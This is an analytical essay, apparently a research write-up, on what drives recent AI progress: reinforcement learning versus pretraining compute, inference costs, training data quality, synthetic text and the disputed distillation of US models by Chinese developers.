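At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curve gives 83% on IFEval, 56% on MMLU-Pro, 54% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark and 42% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Base models already score close to the curve on MMLU-Pro, but far below it on maths and on following instructions. Zhang and colleagues fitted the curve to older models and checked it against newer ones. It fit the newer models well on four of the six benchmarks, but the maths ceiling kept rising, presumably because developers found better ways to train for maths.

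Olmo 3 32B gives a rough check on these numbers, because the model-size formula puts its pretraining at 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The finished Olmo 3.1 scored 94% on IFEval and about 57% on GPQA, well above the curve. But the Olmo base model, before any post-training, scored 78% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks where the curve's ceiling for post-trained models is 70%. The two teams probably ran the tests differently, for example by allowing different amounts of reasoning. The curve is better evidence of which skills post-training improves than of the highest score a model could get.

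It also only partly fits DeepSeek's results. V3-Base gained little on MMLU, as expected of a knowledge test, but R1 scored almost 20 points higher than V3-Base on MMLU-Pro. DeepSeek found that R1's gains over V3 were particularly large in maths and physics, so MMLU-Pro seems to test reasoning as well as knowledge.

### Composer and twenty times more RL

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, ran a larger version of the Olmo 3.1 experiment. Its first coding model, Composer 1, was a mixture of experts specialised for software engineering through RL. For the next version, according to *Introducing Composer 1.5*, Cursor scaled RL "20x further on the same pretrained model" and used more compute on post-training than had gone into pretraining the base model.

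These two statements together give a lower bound on the RL compute used for the earlier model. If "20x" means twenty times the original amount, and that exceeds pretraining compute, then Composer 1's RL must have used more than about 5% of its pretraining compute, which is slightly above R1-Zero's share of chip-hours. Total training compute must then have grown at least 1.9-fold between the two versions, with no change in pretraining.

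Cursor reports that Composer 1.5 quickly passed Composer 1 on its internal benchmark of real coding problems and kept improving as RL continued, especially on difficult tasks. This is good evidence that RL still helped at twenty times the scale, but weaker evidence of how much, because Cursor chose the benchmark and gave no figure for the gain in its text. Composer 1.5 also reasons before it answers, so some of the improvement may come from longer reasoning when the model is used. Cursor also did not say what the same compute would have achieved if used for a better base model.

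For its next model, Composer 2, Cursor took Kimi K2.5, an open base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and pretrained it further on a mix rich in code before starting RL. It found that a lower pretraining loss led to a better agent after RL. Cursor had just increased RL twentyfold, but it evidently still thought more pretraining was worth paying for. *The Batch*, an AI newsletter, reported in *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* that Composer 2.5 followed the same recipe.

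### The tenfold saving

Epoch AI attributes GPT-5's lower training compute to post-training having become a cheaper way to improve a model than pretraining. Until about September 2024, most developers used roughly 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. With the new methods for training reasoning models, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. If pretraining costs $200 million and post-training costs $2 million, tripling pretraining costs another $400 million, while tripling post-training costs another $4 million.

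Epoch estimates that a model with reasoning training needs only about a tenth as much pretraining compute to match an older-style model. To illustrate the ratio, it compares a developer that spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on older post-training with one that spends $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on reasoning training. The total falls from $202 million to $22 million, a 9.2-fold saving.

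Epoch warns that the tenfold figure rests on limited data and varies with the benchmark. DeepSeek's scores suggest it could vary enormously. The same RL run raised V3-Base by 62 points on AIME and by 1.7 on MMLU, so the saving would be huge if calculated from AIME but might be close to nothing if calculated from MMLU.

The saving may also depend on how many tries the model gets. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports controlled experiments on chess puzzles with models of 20 to 680 million parameters, each trained with many splits of compute between pretraining and RL. When a model had one attempt at each puzzle, RL consistently helped, and the best share of compute for RL grew with total compute. When it had 16 attempts, RL helped less, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute. A likely explanation is that RL partly teaches a model to give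 on its first try an answer it would otherwise have found within a few tries.

Savings of this kind encourage developers to increase RL quickly, but they can do so without adding much to total training compute only while RL is a small share of it. At the tenfold growth every four months that Epoch cites, RL that starts at 1% of pretraining compute would match it after eight months and reach ten times it after a year. In September 2025, Epoch therefore thought this growth could not last much more than a year.

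Composer 1.5 suggests that RL's share may have grown more slowly than tenfold every four months, at least outside the largest labs. At that rate, R1-Zero's 3.6% of pretraining would have grown to about 36 times pretraining in a year. Cursor released Composer 1.5 about a year after R1 and claimed only that post-training had passed pretraining. A company advertising its RL would probably have mentioned a multiple that large. However, the two companies used different base models and trained on different tasks.

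### From open models to closed ones

DeepSeek's failures with small models are a reason to expect RL to do more for closed frontier models than it does in most open experiments, whose base models have a few billion to a few tens of billions of parameters. Olmo 3 gives less support for this. Its 32-billion-parameter model gained 6.3 points on AIME 2025 between fine-tuning and step 750 of RL, and the 7-billion version gained 7.0 by the end of its post-training. But both had already learned to reason from other models' answers, so they had less left to learn from RL. V3-Base, the largest base model here with published scores before and after RL, used about a sixtieth of the middle estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute, so we can only extrapolate how RL works on a base as large as GPT-4.5.

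The tasks differ too. DeepSeek's RL problems included 26,000 in maths, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 17,000 programming contest problems. It did little RL on software engineering because checking each attempt took too long, and R1 beat V3 by only 7 points on SWE-Bench Verified. Companies that sell coding agents have put more effort into such tasks. Cognition, the maker of Devin, reports in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* that its model kept improving with more training steps after it greatly increased the number of RL environments and improved the data. The open experiments are therefore a better guide to RL on maths than to RL on the long software tasks METR uses to measure time horizons, where they may well understate what RL can do.

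Training recipes become harder to compare as companies build on open models without publishing the rest of their training. Anyone can download Composer 2.5's starting point, Kimi K2.5, but Cursor hasn't disclosed the data it used for further pretraining and fine-tuning. An outsider who compared the two models would measure the combined effect of the extra pretraining and the RL.

The hardest problem is that a base model may have seen a lot of reasoning before RL begins. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages in V3-Base's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base had seen a significant amount of reasoning text. RL may then have drawn out a skill that the base had partly learned. To test this, they applied about 10,000 steps of RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. It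 reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own post-trained version, so RL can apparently teach some reasoning without that exposure. The gain was much smaller than R1-Zero's, but the model was also much smaller, so the experiment doesn't show how much the exposure mattered. The result is also at odds with DeepSeek's failure to improve its earlier 7-billion-parameter model, unless a base specialised in maths makes up for its size.

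Olmo 3's developers deliberately included reasoning text in a late phase of pretraining, which they call midtraining, to prepare the model for post-training. They also released versions trained with RL directly from the base model, after removing RL problems that overlapped with the pretraining data. Earlier researchers, using base models with undisclosed training data, had found that meaningless rewards in some cases improved scores as much as correct ones. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that the training data for such models may have included the test questions.

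Closed labs could also be adding reasoning text to pretraining, and outsiders would have no way to check. If two labs produce equally capable models, but one lab's model learned more of its reasoning in pretraining, RL will seem to have contributed less at that lab.

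## How much of the gain comes from inference compute

Part of R1-Zero's large gain on AIME came from writing longer answers, which take extra computation on every question. Developers pay for training once, but this computation adds to the cost of every use. If most recent gains come from longer reasoning, the best results will be expensive to get, and people who track only training compute will miss much of what drives progress.

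Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argued in a series of essays in late 2025 that most of the gains come from longer reasoning. He found that a reasoning model that writes no more than its predecessor is only slightly better than it. RL mainly lets the model make good use of reasoning up to 30 times longer. Each tenfold increase in RL compute improves the model only about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute. Since RL already takes a large share of training compute, Ord concluded that companies could not afford many more such increases, and that further scaling would have to come mostly from inference.

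### Comparing models at equal length

To separate the gain from RL from the gain from longer reasoning, Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, which can reason at different lengths, with the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5. He assumed that Anthropic had built Sonnet 3.7 on the older model. For each benchmark, he plotted Sonnet 3.7's score against the number of tokens it wrote, on a logarithmic scale, and the points fell close to a straight line. He followed the line back to the number of tokens the older model used. He credited the gap between the line and the older model's score at that length to RL, and the rest of the gain to longer reasoning.

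| Benchmark | Points from RL at equal length | Points from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hard competition maths) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice AIME problems) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Two Epoch AI researchers had earlier split the gain about evenly between RL and inference compute, using the score of Sonnet 3.7 with reasoning switched off to measure the effect of RL alone. But even with reasoning off, Sonnet 3.7 wrote answers about twice as long as the older model's, a difference that Ord's method corrects for.

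Ord's percentages come from counting RL first, though, which is only one of the two possible orders in the toy model. Using the other order would require the older model's score with 30 times as many tokens. One critic asked him whether xAI could have matched the finished Grok 4 by taking the model from before nearly all of its RL and letting it run 100 times longer. Ord replied that most of RL's benefit comes from making long reasoning productive. So the 82% on MATH is the part of the gain that users have to pay for with every question, but Anthropic could not have achieved it without RL.

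The assumption about the base model matters too. If Anthropic also improved the base between the two versions, some of the 6 points came from pretraining or data rather than RL. Ord notes that this would only strengthen his conclusion. But a better base might also gain more from each extra token of reasoning, in which case some of the 28 points would also come from the base.

### Reading OpenAI's o1 chart

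The claim about RL's poor returns comes mainly from a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. One panel plots the AIME score against RL compute and the other against inference compute. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic and cover about a hundredfold increase, but OpenAI removed the numbers. Ord read the RL panel as rising from about 33% to 66%, and the inference panel from about 20% to 80%.

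That is 16.5 points for each tenfold increase in RL and 30 points for each tenfold increase in inference. Ord rounds the ratio to a half, so to climb from 20% to 80%, a model needs either 100 times as much inference or 10,000 times as much RL. The rounding is reasonable. The climb takes about 4,300 times as much RL if each tenfold increase keeps adding 16.5 points, and about 11,000 times as much if returns follow the S-shaped curve that the ECI uses. OpenAI's later chart for o3, its next major reasoning model, rises from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL, which implies that the same climb takes between 4,500 and 7,400 times as much RL.

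Comparisons between finished models look consistent with this. If RL's slope is half that of inference, ten times as much RL should improve scores as much as using about three times as many tokens (the square root of ten). o3 had about ten times as much RL as o1, and o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match o3. Similarly, o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same scores on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond. Ord thinks this fits a tenfold increase in RL from o3 to GPT-5, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much RL GPT-5 had.

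These comparisons can't separate RL from OpenAI's other changes. Between o1 and GPT-5, OpenAI may have used a different base model, better tasks or better methods, and the threefold saving in tokens would include the effects of all of them. Ord acknowledges that gains from other sources inflate RL's apparent effect when outsiders compare released models. His evidence that other companies do no better is that their models are about as good as OpenAI's, but a model's overall quality is weak evidence of how quickly performance improves as any one ingredient is scaled up.

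Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with Ord that more inference is often more efficient than more RL for problems a model can already solve with enough reasoning. It questions Ord's estimate of the slope, because he had to read it from a few points on an unlabelled axis and because better RL methods can change the slope substantially.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) gives some evidence on that last point. It models the score R after an amount of RL compute C as

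R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B),

where R₀ is the score before RL, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which half of the possible gain has arrived, and B controls how quickly the gain arrives. The ceiling and the efficiency both varied between RL methods, and some methods that looked better in small runs did worse when extrapolated to large ones. Epoch AI notes that the slope of the best recipe was more than twice that of GRPO, the standard method DeepSeek used for R1. If OpenAI could double the slope on its own chart, the climb from 20% to 80% would take 100 times as much RL instead of 10,000, and RL would scale as well as inference does. The experiments were far smaller than o1's training, so this is a reason to distrust Ord's number more than a reason to believe a different one.

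The middle of such a curve is nearly straight on a logarithmic axis, which is why Ord could fit a line. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested how far such fits can be extrapolated. Both the full curve and a straight line fitted the observed data almost perfectly, and in maths they also predicted scores well at up to twice the compute. Predictions for coding and planning were less reliable. Ord extends his line to thousands of times the compute, and in his most quoted estimate to a million times.

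The slope also seems to depend on the base model. In the chess experiments of *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, models pretrained on more tokens gained more from each tenfold increase in RL, so o1's slope probably doesn't apply to larger base models.

### From a slope to a millionfold increase

Ord's estimate that RL compute must grow a millionfold to match one GPT generation combines two conversion rates. Each GPT generation up to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Earlier research suggests that 100 times as much training compute improves performance about as much as 1,000 times as much inference compute, or three tenfold increases. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, it needs six, which is a millionfold.

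*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) offers a reason for RL's poor returns. In pretraining, the model sees the correct next token after every prediction. With a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, each one conveys at most about 16 bits of information, and about 3 bits once the model is good at guessing. In RL with pass-or-fail grading, the model gets at most one bit per attempt, and the full bit only on problems it solves half the time. Over a 10,000-token attempt, that is 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than in late pretraining. For long software tasks, where an attempt may run to a million tokens, the gap is a hundred times wider.

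These are upper limits on what a model could learn. Ord notes that the bits are not equally useful, because whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment rarely is.

A critic found a more basic problem. Suppose RL always needs k times as much compute as pretraining to learn the same amount. Then

score = a + b log(C / k) = (a − b log k) + b log C.

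The factor k shifts the whole line to the right but doesn't change its slope b. A constant inefficiency, however large, would therefore raise the compute RL needs without making it scale worse. The slope is flatter only if RL becomes less efficient as training goes on.

Performance may well rise more slowly with RL compute than with pretraining compute because answers get longer during RL. R1-Zero's answers grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps. If that pattern holds, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times as much compute gives only ten times as many steps. That would halve the slope of performance against the logarithm of compute. Ord accepted this correction and thought growing length might explain much of the effect. It doesn't explain all of it, because his figures make RL's slope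 a third of pretraining's, with RL needing six tenfold increases in compute to match the gain from two in pretraining.

The critic guessed that RL would be between 1.5 and 2 times flatter than pretraining, partly because developers can limit answer length and add training tasks as they add compute. On that guess, matching a GPT generation would take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much RL, rather than a million times. xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that RL already used about half of its training compute, so a 1,000-fold increase in RL would multiply the total by about 500. Ord's conclusion that RL could soon no longer be scaled up without greatly increasing total training compute therefore depends much more on RL's share of that compute than on the disputed slope.

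In October 2025 he expected perhaps one more tenfold increase in RL before that point. The highest ECI score has kept rising since, but this doesn't test the slope, because developers also had better methods, better data and larger base models.

### What a task costs beside a person's wages

Exam scores don't show whether longer reasoning is affordable. Ord addressed this question in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, using a METR chart that plots each model's time horizon against its budget per task. He divided the budget by the horizon to get an hourly cost, where the hours are the time a person would need. A model that needs $20 per task to reach a two-hour horizon costs $10 an hour.

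At low budgets, extra spending lengthens the horizon more than proportionally, so the hourly cost falls, but returns later diminish and the hourly cost rises again. The lowest hourly cost, which Ord calls the sweet spot, ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer. Models cost far more near the top of their range. Grok 4 rose to $13 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, so Ord saw "moderate evidence" that part of METR's trend came from unsustainable spending.

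He acknowledged that the chart covered few models and that METR had estimated the OpenAI models' costs from o1's high prices, so their true costs could be several times lower.

*Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, by the AI-safety research group Redwood Research, distinguishes between a model spending more on the same task and a model spending more because it now completes tasks that would also take a person longer. Suppose a model spends $2 on a one-hour task and its successor spends $16 on an eight-hour task. Spending has grown eightfold, but so has the cost of an engineer doing the work, from $120 to $960, so the model costs about 1.7% as much as the engineer in both cases. Only spending that grows as a fraction of the human cost will eventually make AI uneconomic.

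Redwood Research followed up with an analysis of METR's data. For each model, it took the successful runs on tasks close to the model's 50% time horizon and divided the estimated cost of the tokens by the cost of the human work. The ratio was roughly 3% for recent frontier models and had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours. The analysis also measured horizons when a run counted as a success only if it stayed under a spending cap. Tight caps ruled out some models, but the horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months both with no cap and with caps between a quarter and a thirty-second of the human cost.

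The two analyses differ so much partly because METR fits a time horizon to tasks of all lengths, so GPT-5's horizon of about two hours depends partly on its successes on much longer tasks. Ord's budget has to be big enough to pay for those longer tasks, but he divides it by the shorter horizon to get an hourly cost. GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, while Ord's method needs a budget of more than $10. Across models, the Redwood analysis found that his method overstates the typical hourly cost by 9 to 64 times. This criticism of his cost levels seems right, and because the error varies so much between models, his trend is hard to trust too.

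The 3% figure counts only successful runs, which are probably cheaper. Including failures noticeably raised the costs of o1-preview, o1 and o3 but barely changed those of most other models. A model that fails half the time needs about two attempts per success, which would raise 3% to about 6%, excluding the cost of human checking. The human times are also uncertain, and ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 for a systematic error in them would put the 3% figure anywhere between about 1.3% and 7%.

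Nguyen and Fithian find that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI, which is a problem for the trend. A 30-minute task costs ten times as much in human wages as a 3-minute task but is hardly more difficult for a model, so the cost ratio could fall as models move to longer tasks, without any improvement in efficiency. Comparisons among recent models are safer because their horizons are longer than 30 minutes.

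Redwood's evidence is strong enough to reject the claim that METR's trend depended on spending ever more relative to human wages. It does not refute Ord's other claim, because a model could get most of its improvement from writing 30 times as many tokens and still cost only a few per cent as much as an engineer.

### Holding the budget fixed

Comparing the old and new models' scores at the same inference budget shows how much of the new model's gain comes from inference. Any gain that remains at equal budgets comes from training or other improvements, and the extra gain when the new model gets its normal budget comes from using more inference. Both sides use this test, but Ord fixed the number of tokens, while the Redwood analysis capped cost as a fraction of wages.

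The share of a capability gain attributed to inference compute depends on the unit used to measure that compute. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score around 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2, set to low reasoning effort, needed about 5 million in December. That is almost nine times fewer tokens, but only about a threefold saving in money, because GPT-5.2's tokens cost more. Comparing models at equal token counts favours larger ones, because each of their tokens takes more computation. Comparing them at equal cost corrects for that, but cost also depends on the developer's profit margin and the price of chips. Outsiders would ideally hold the number of operations fixed, but developers of closed models don't publish it.

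Budget curves also depend on how researchers make them. METR cuts off runs when the money runs out, so an agent that leaves its answer to the end scores badly at small budgets. The same agent might do much better if it knew its limit in advance. Handicapping short runs this way makes the gains from inference look too large. Ord has accepted that METR's curves don't show the best a model could do at each price.

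### How fast a given score gets cheaper

A fixed budget also buys more each year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year in maths and 7- to 10-fold in games. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, the full report behind that summary, dates the trend from 2023.

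One of Roodman and Bye's examples is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond. In January 2025 a model in OpenAI's o3 series could reach it for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did so for four hundredths of a cent, a 725-fold drop. That is about 80-fold a year, far above the average, because prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score. They estimate that prices fall 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability. If so, part of the early price drop comes from shrinking profit margins, and the computation needed for the same score falls more slowly than the price.

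*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses a different method and finds a much slower decline. Zhu built a price index from 21,024 posted prices and a capability scale fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold. The index covers models across the market, while Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest way to reach each score. It also tracks the price per token, so it misses savings from models that need fewer tokens. Zhu could not establish any decline in the price of a completed task, but those data included only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier and couldn't test Epoch's result.

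Zhu also found that six benchmarks had patterns consistent with models having seen the test material in training. Removing them left the ranking of models almost unchanged, but in two of three statistical treatments it roughly halved the part of the price decline that came from rising capability. Epoch's figure could have a similar weakness. If a cheap new model has seen the questions, its price for a 75% score is not really the price of the ability the score used to indicate.

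Suppose a new model needs 30 times as much reasoning to reach some result. If prices fell 13-fold a year, it would take about 16 months for the longer answer to cost what the shorter one originally did. At fivefold a year, the low end of Epoch AI's earlier estimate, it would take a little over two years. At Zhu's rate it would take nearly seven, though that doesn't account for models learning to reason in fewer tokens.

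Models can learn to solve problems with less computation because long reasoning can serve as training data. Once a model that uses a lot of computation has worked through many problems, its developer can train a smaller or less verbose model on the correct solutions, as DeepSeek did with R1's answers. Anthropic considerably shortened Claude's reasoning between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Better software for running models also saves computation, and newer chips are better suited to running them. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

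The share of a gain that comes from inference depends on when it is measured. An outsider who tests a new model on release may find that most of its improvement disappears when it has to answer briefly. A year later, a successor may give the same answers briefly, and an outsider running the same test would attribute the gain to training. The successor may have learned some of this from the first model's long answers, in which case the first model's inference compute helped produce its successor's training data.

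Epoch AI expects that a model below some size can't be a good general agent however well its developer distils it, and notes that heavily distilled models tend to be brittle and to look better on benchmarks than in use. Falling prices also don't help with the newest capabilities, which will still need long, expensive reasoning when they first appear. Ord doubts that ordinary users will pay for that. Many now pay around a dollar a day, and he thinks ten dollars a day is near the limit for most people, so after one tenfold increase in reasoning per question, further increases would have to wait for costs to fall. His critics answer that longer reasoning lets models do longer tasks, which are worth more. That argument is more convincing for software companies, which can compare the bill with an engineer's salary, than for people who pay $20 a month to ask questions.

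## Why the contribution of data is hardest to see

A developer can improve a model by improving its training data, often without using more computation. It can collect more text, filter out poor text, or change the mix, for example by including more code. It can also train on synthetic text from a stronger model, pay experts to write examples for fine-tuning, or build automatically graded tasks for RL. Developers of closed models publish very little about this work, and people estimating the sources of progress from outside tend to attribute the gains to something else.

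| Change to the data | Where outside estimates usually put the gain |
|---|---|
| More distinct text | Training compute |
| Better filtering | Algorithmic progress |
| A different mix of text | Algorithmic progress |
| Synthetic text from a stronger model | Algorithmic progress, without the stronger model's compute |
| Expert-written examples | Post-training |
| Automatically graded tasks | RL compute |

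### Where the gains from data go

More text looks like more compute, because the model-size formula for compute multiplies active parameters by training tokens. The formula counts a repeated token the same as a new one. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) recounts a 2023 finding by Muennighoff and colleagues that up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as new text, and that the benefit of further passes fell quickly. Suppose two developers train identical models on 15 trillion tokens, one using only distinct tokens and the other repeating 1.5 trillion tokens ten times. Both use the same compute, but the second model should be worse. An outsider who knew only the compute would attribute the difference to the second developer's methods.

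Better filtering lowers the loss that a model reaches with a given amount of compute, and the residual method counts any such improvement as algorithmic progress. Some developers also measure data improvements as compute-equivalent gains. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how a team tested each proposed change to its data mixture, training recipe or number formats on a "ladder" of increasingly large models. The team fitted a curve of loss against compute for the existing recipe and used it to calculate each change's compute-equivalent gain, which it calls compute efficiency. The team therefore has a separate figure for each change, while outsiders see only the combined result.

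Data that helps a small model may give a large one a bigger or smaller benefit. Beam's final run repeated some datasets many times, so the team also had to restrict the data in its small test runs to capture the effect of repetition. *Advancement or Acceleration?* (2026) examines whether good data only helps a model reach the same capabilities with less training, or lets it reach capabilities that more compute on poor data would not produce. If it only speeds up training, the advantage shrinks as compute budgets grow. The paper's experiments stop at 1.1 billion parameters, so they can't settle the question for frontier models.

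### Experiments that change only the data

Open projects can hold the model and the compute fixed and change one part of the data at a time. *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes a method for preparing web text, tested three steps this way. Performance fell when near-duplicate pages were left in, and it also fell when pages were sampled uniformly instead of by value. Removing the filter that uses a model to judge quality barely changed performance, but the full set of filters kept twice as much high-quality text. That filter would look useless in a test with fixed compute, although it could matter a great deal to a developer who was running out of text.

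The largest effect comes from DatologyAI, which sells data curation to other companies and so has a commercial interest in the result. It compared models that read both images and text and differed only in the curation of their pretraining data. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reports that the models with curated data were right 17.6 percentage points more often at the same answer length. The gap was 16.7 points for models with one billion parameters, 15.6 for two billion and 21.2 for four billion. Curation also made the answers shorter, so an outsider could mistake part of its benefit for progress in inference. In Ord's comparison of Claude models at equal length, the rest would have counted as a gain from RL.

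A small change in the mix of training data can change benchmark scores a lot. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes two training runs that started from the same saved copy of a small model and differed only in that 7% of the data in one run consisted of instructions and answers. That run scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, with comparable gains on tests of maths and programming. The researchers point out that this is enough to reorder public leaderboards. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the format of test questions, so the result is better evidence of how easily data changes scores than of how much it improves a model.

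Most of these models are tiny by frontier standards. Large developers also use small models to choose their data, because training a full-size model on every candidate dataset would cost too much. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) questions this practice. Researchers usually train the small models with the same settings, such as the learning rate, for every dataset, so one dataset can perform worse than another because the settings suited it less.

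### Better tasks for reinforcement learning

Better tasks can also do more for RL than extra compute. *RLVE* (2025) tested this on one of the strongest 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models. The researchers built 400 environments (programs that generate problems and check the answers) and adjusted the difficulty as the model improved. Training on all of them raised the average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 points. Continuing the model's original RL with more than three times the compute raised it by only 0.49 points. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the new tasks, since the model had already learned much of what the old ones could teach it. But a developer of a closed model could be in the same position, and outsiders who plotted its score against RL compute could not tell whether the tasks had changed during training.

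Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that data and compute are complements, so spending heavily on one and little on the other wastes most of the money. They expected a typical task to take 500,000 tokens per attempt within a year. At $15 per million tokens, the price of Grok 4's output, 64 attempts at one task cost $480 in compute per training run, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task in five runs. Paying only $100 for such a task would be a false economy. Their company, Mechanize, sells RL tasks, so it benefits if labs believe this. The $15 is also a retail price that includes xAI's profit margin, so the compute probably costs less. The general argument still seems right to the extent that bad tasks teach the model little. It also implies that part of the gain from RL belongs jointly to the tasks and the compute, like the joint points from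 RL and long reasoning in the toy model.

### The compute behind synthetic text

Generating synthetic text takes compute that published totals often omit. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) compares training runs with and without synthetic text, matched by the number of tokens processed. The synthetic text improved scores by 0.14% to 3.74%, depending on the benchmark, but the comparison leaves out the compute used to generate that text.

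The missing compute can be large. As in RL, training on a token takes about three times as many operations per active parameter as writing it, but here one model (the teacher) writes and another (the student) learns. If the student reads each token once, then

generation compute / training compute = teacher's active parameters / (3 × student's active parameters).

If a teacher model is ten times the size of the student, generating a token takes 3.3 times as much compute as training the student on it. If 30% of the student's training tokens are synthetic, generating them takes about as much compute as training the student. If the developer also discards three out of four drafts, generation takes about four times as much compute as training. An outsider who applied the model-size formula to the student would miss all the compute used for generation and conclude that the developer had found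 a remarkably efficient way to train.

### Distillation and what a capability cost to create

The cost of training a distilled model leaves out the cost of developing its teacher. This omission is much larger when the teacher belongs to another company, because the student's developer never paid to create it. Distillation is therefore the main confound in using open models to estimate what a capability costs. In DeepSeek's own experiments, a smaller model improved far more when trained on R1's answers than when trained directly with RL. If R1 itself learned from OpenAI's models, its low price doesn't show what it would cost to develop such reasoning without them.

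Within days of DeepSeek releasing R1 in January 2025, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there was substantial evidence that the company had distilled OpenAI's models. In its published explanation, DeepSeek says its base model picked up OpenAI's answers from ordinary web pages. According to the law and policy site Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs.

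The same month, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed 3.4 million of these to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax, which leaves few for DeepSeek. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story. In June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of conducting another 28.8 million exchanges in six weeks, according to the security news site CyberScoop. Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026) reported that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*.

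MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are almost six times the number of fine-tuning examples Ai2 used for Olmo 3, so they could supply a whole stage of post-training. But we don't know how many of them MiniMax trained on. In a September 2026 joint advisory on Chinese distillation, the NSA, CISA and the FBI alleged that MiniMax also used Claude Code for ordinary software development.

The advisory accuses six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. It also calls DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the "true cost" of distilled data. The agencies are right that the figure doesn't show what V3's abilities cost to create, but the large missing cost is the development of the models that produced that data, which American companies paid for. The tokens themselves would have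 been cheap. At $25 per million, the price of Opus output, ten billion tokens cost $250,000, less than 5% of DeepSeek's figure. Ten billion tokens is also less than 0.1% of the text DeepSeek used to pretrain V3, so distillation on that scale would matter mostly in post-training.

The advisory says DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 by distilling models that include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but those two models came out months after R1 and V3. The agencies may mean the updated versions that DeepSeek released during 2025, but then the list is little help in understanding the $5.6 million run. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies offer no cost accounting of their own. According to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), China's commerce ministry called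 the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too. Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026) reports that Beijing had already accused American companies of training on Chinese models' outputs.

The most detailed argument has been over Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in mid-July 2026. The White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Huang Zhenxin, a Moonshot executive, denied it and credited the gains to new architecture, according to 李's *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (2026). Moonshot says K3 scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as its previous model, K2. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, joked that the company must have set a world record, since Fable came out on 1 July and K3 followed 15 days later, according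 to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. The short gap would be a good argument against the claim that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's answers alone, but it does little to rebut the claim that Moonshot used older Claude models, which the September advisory also lists.

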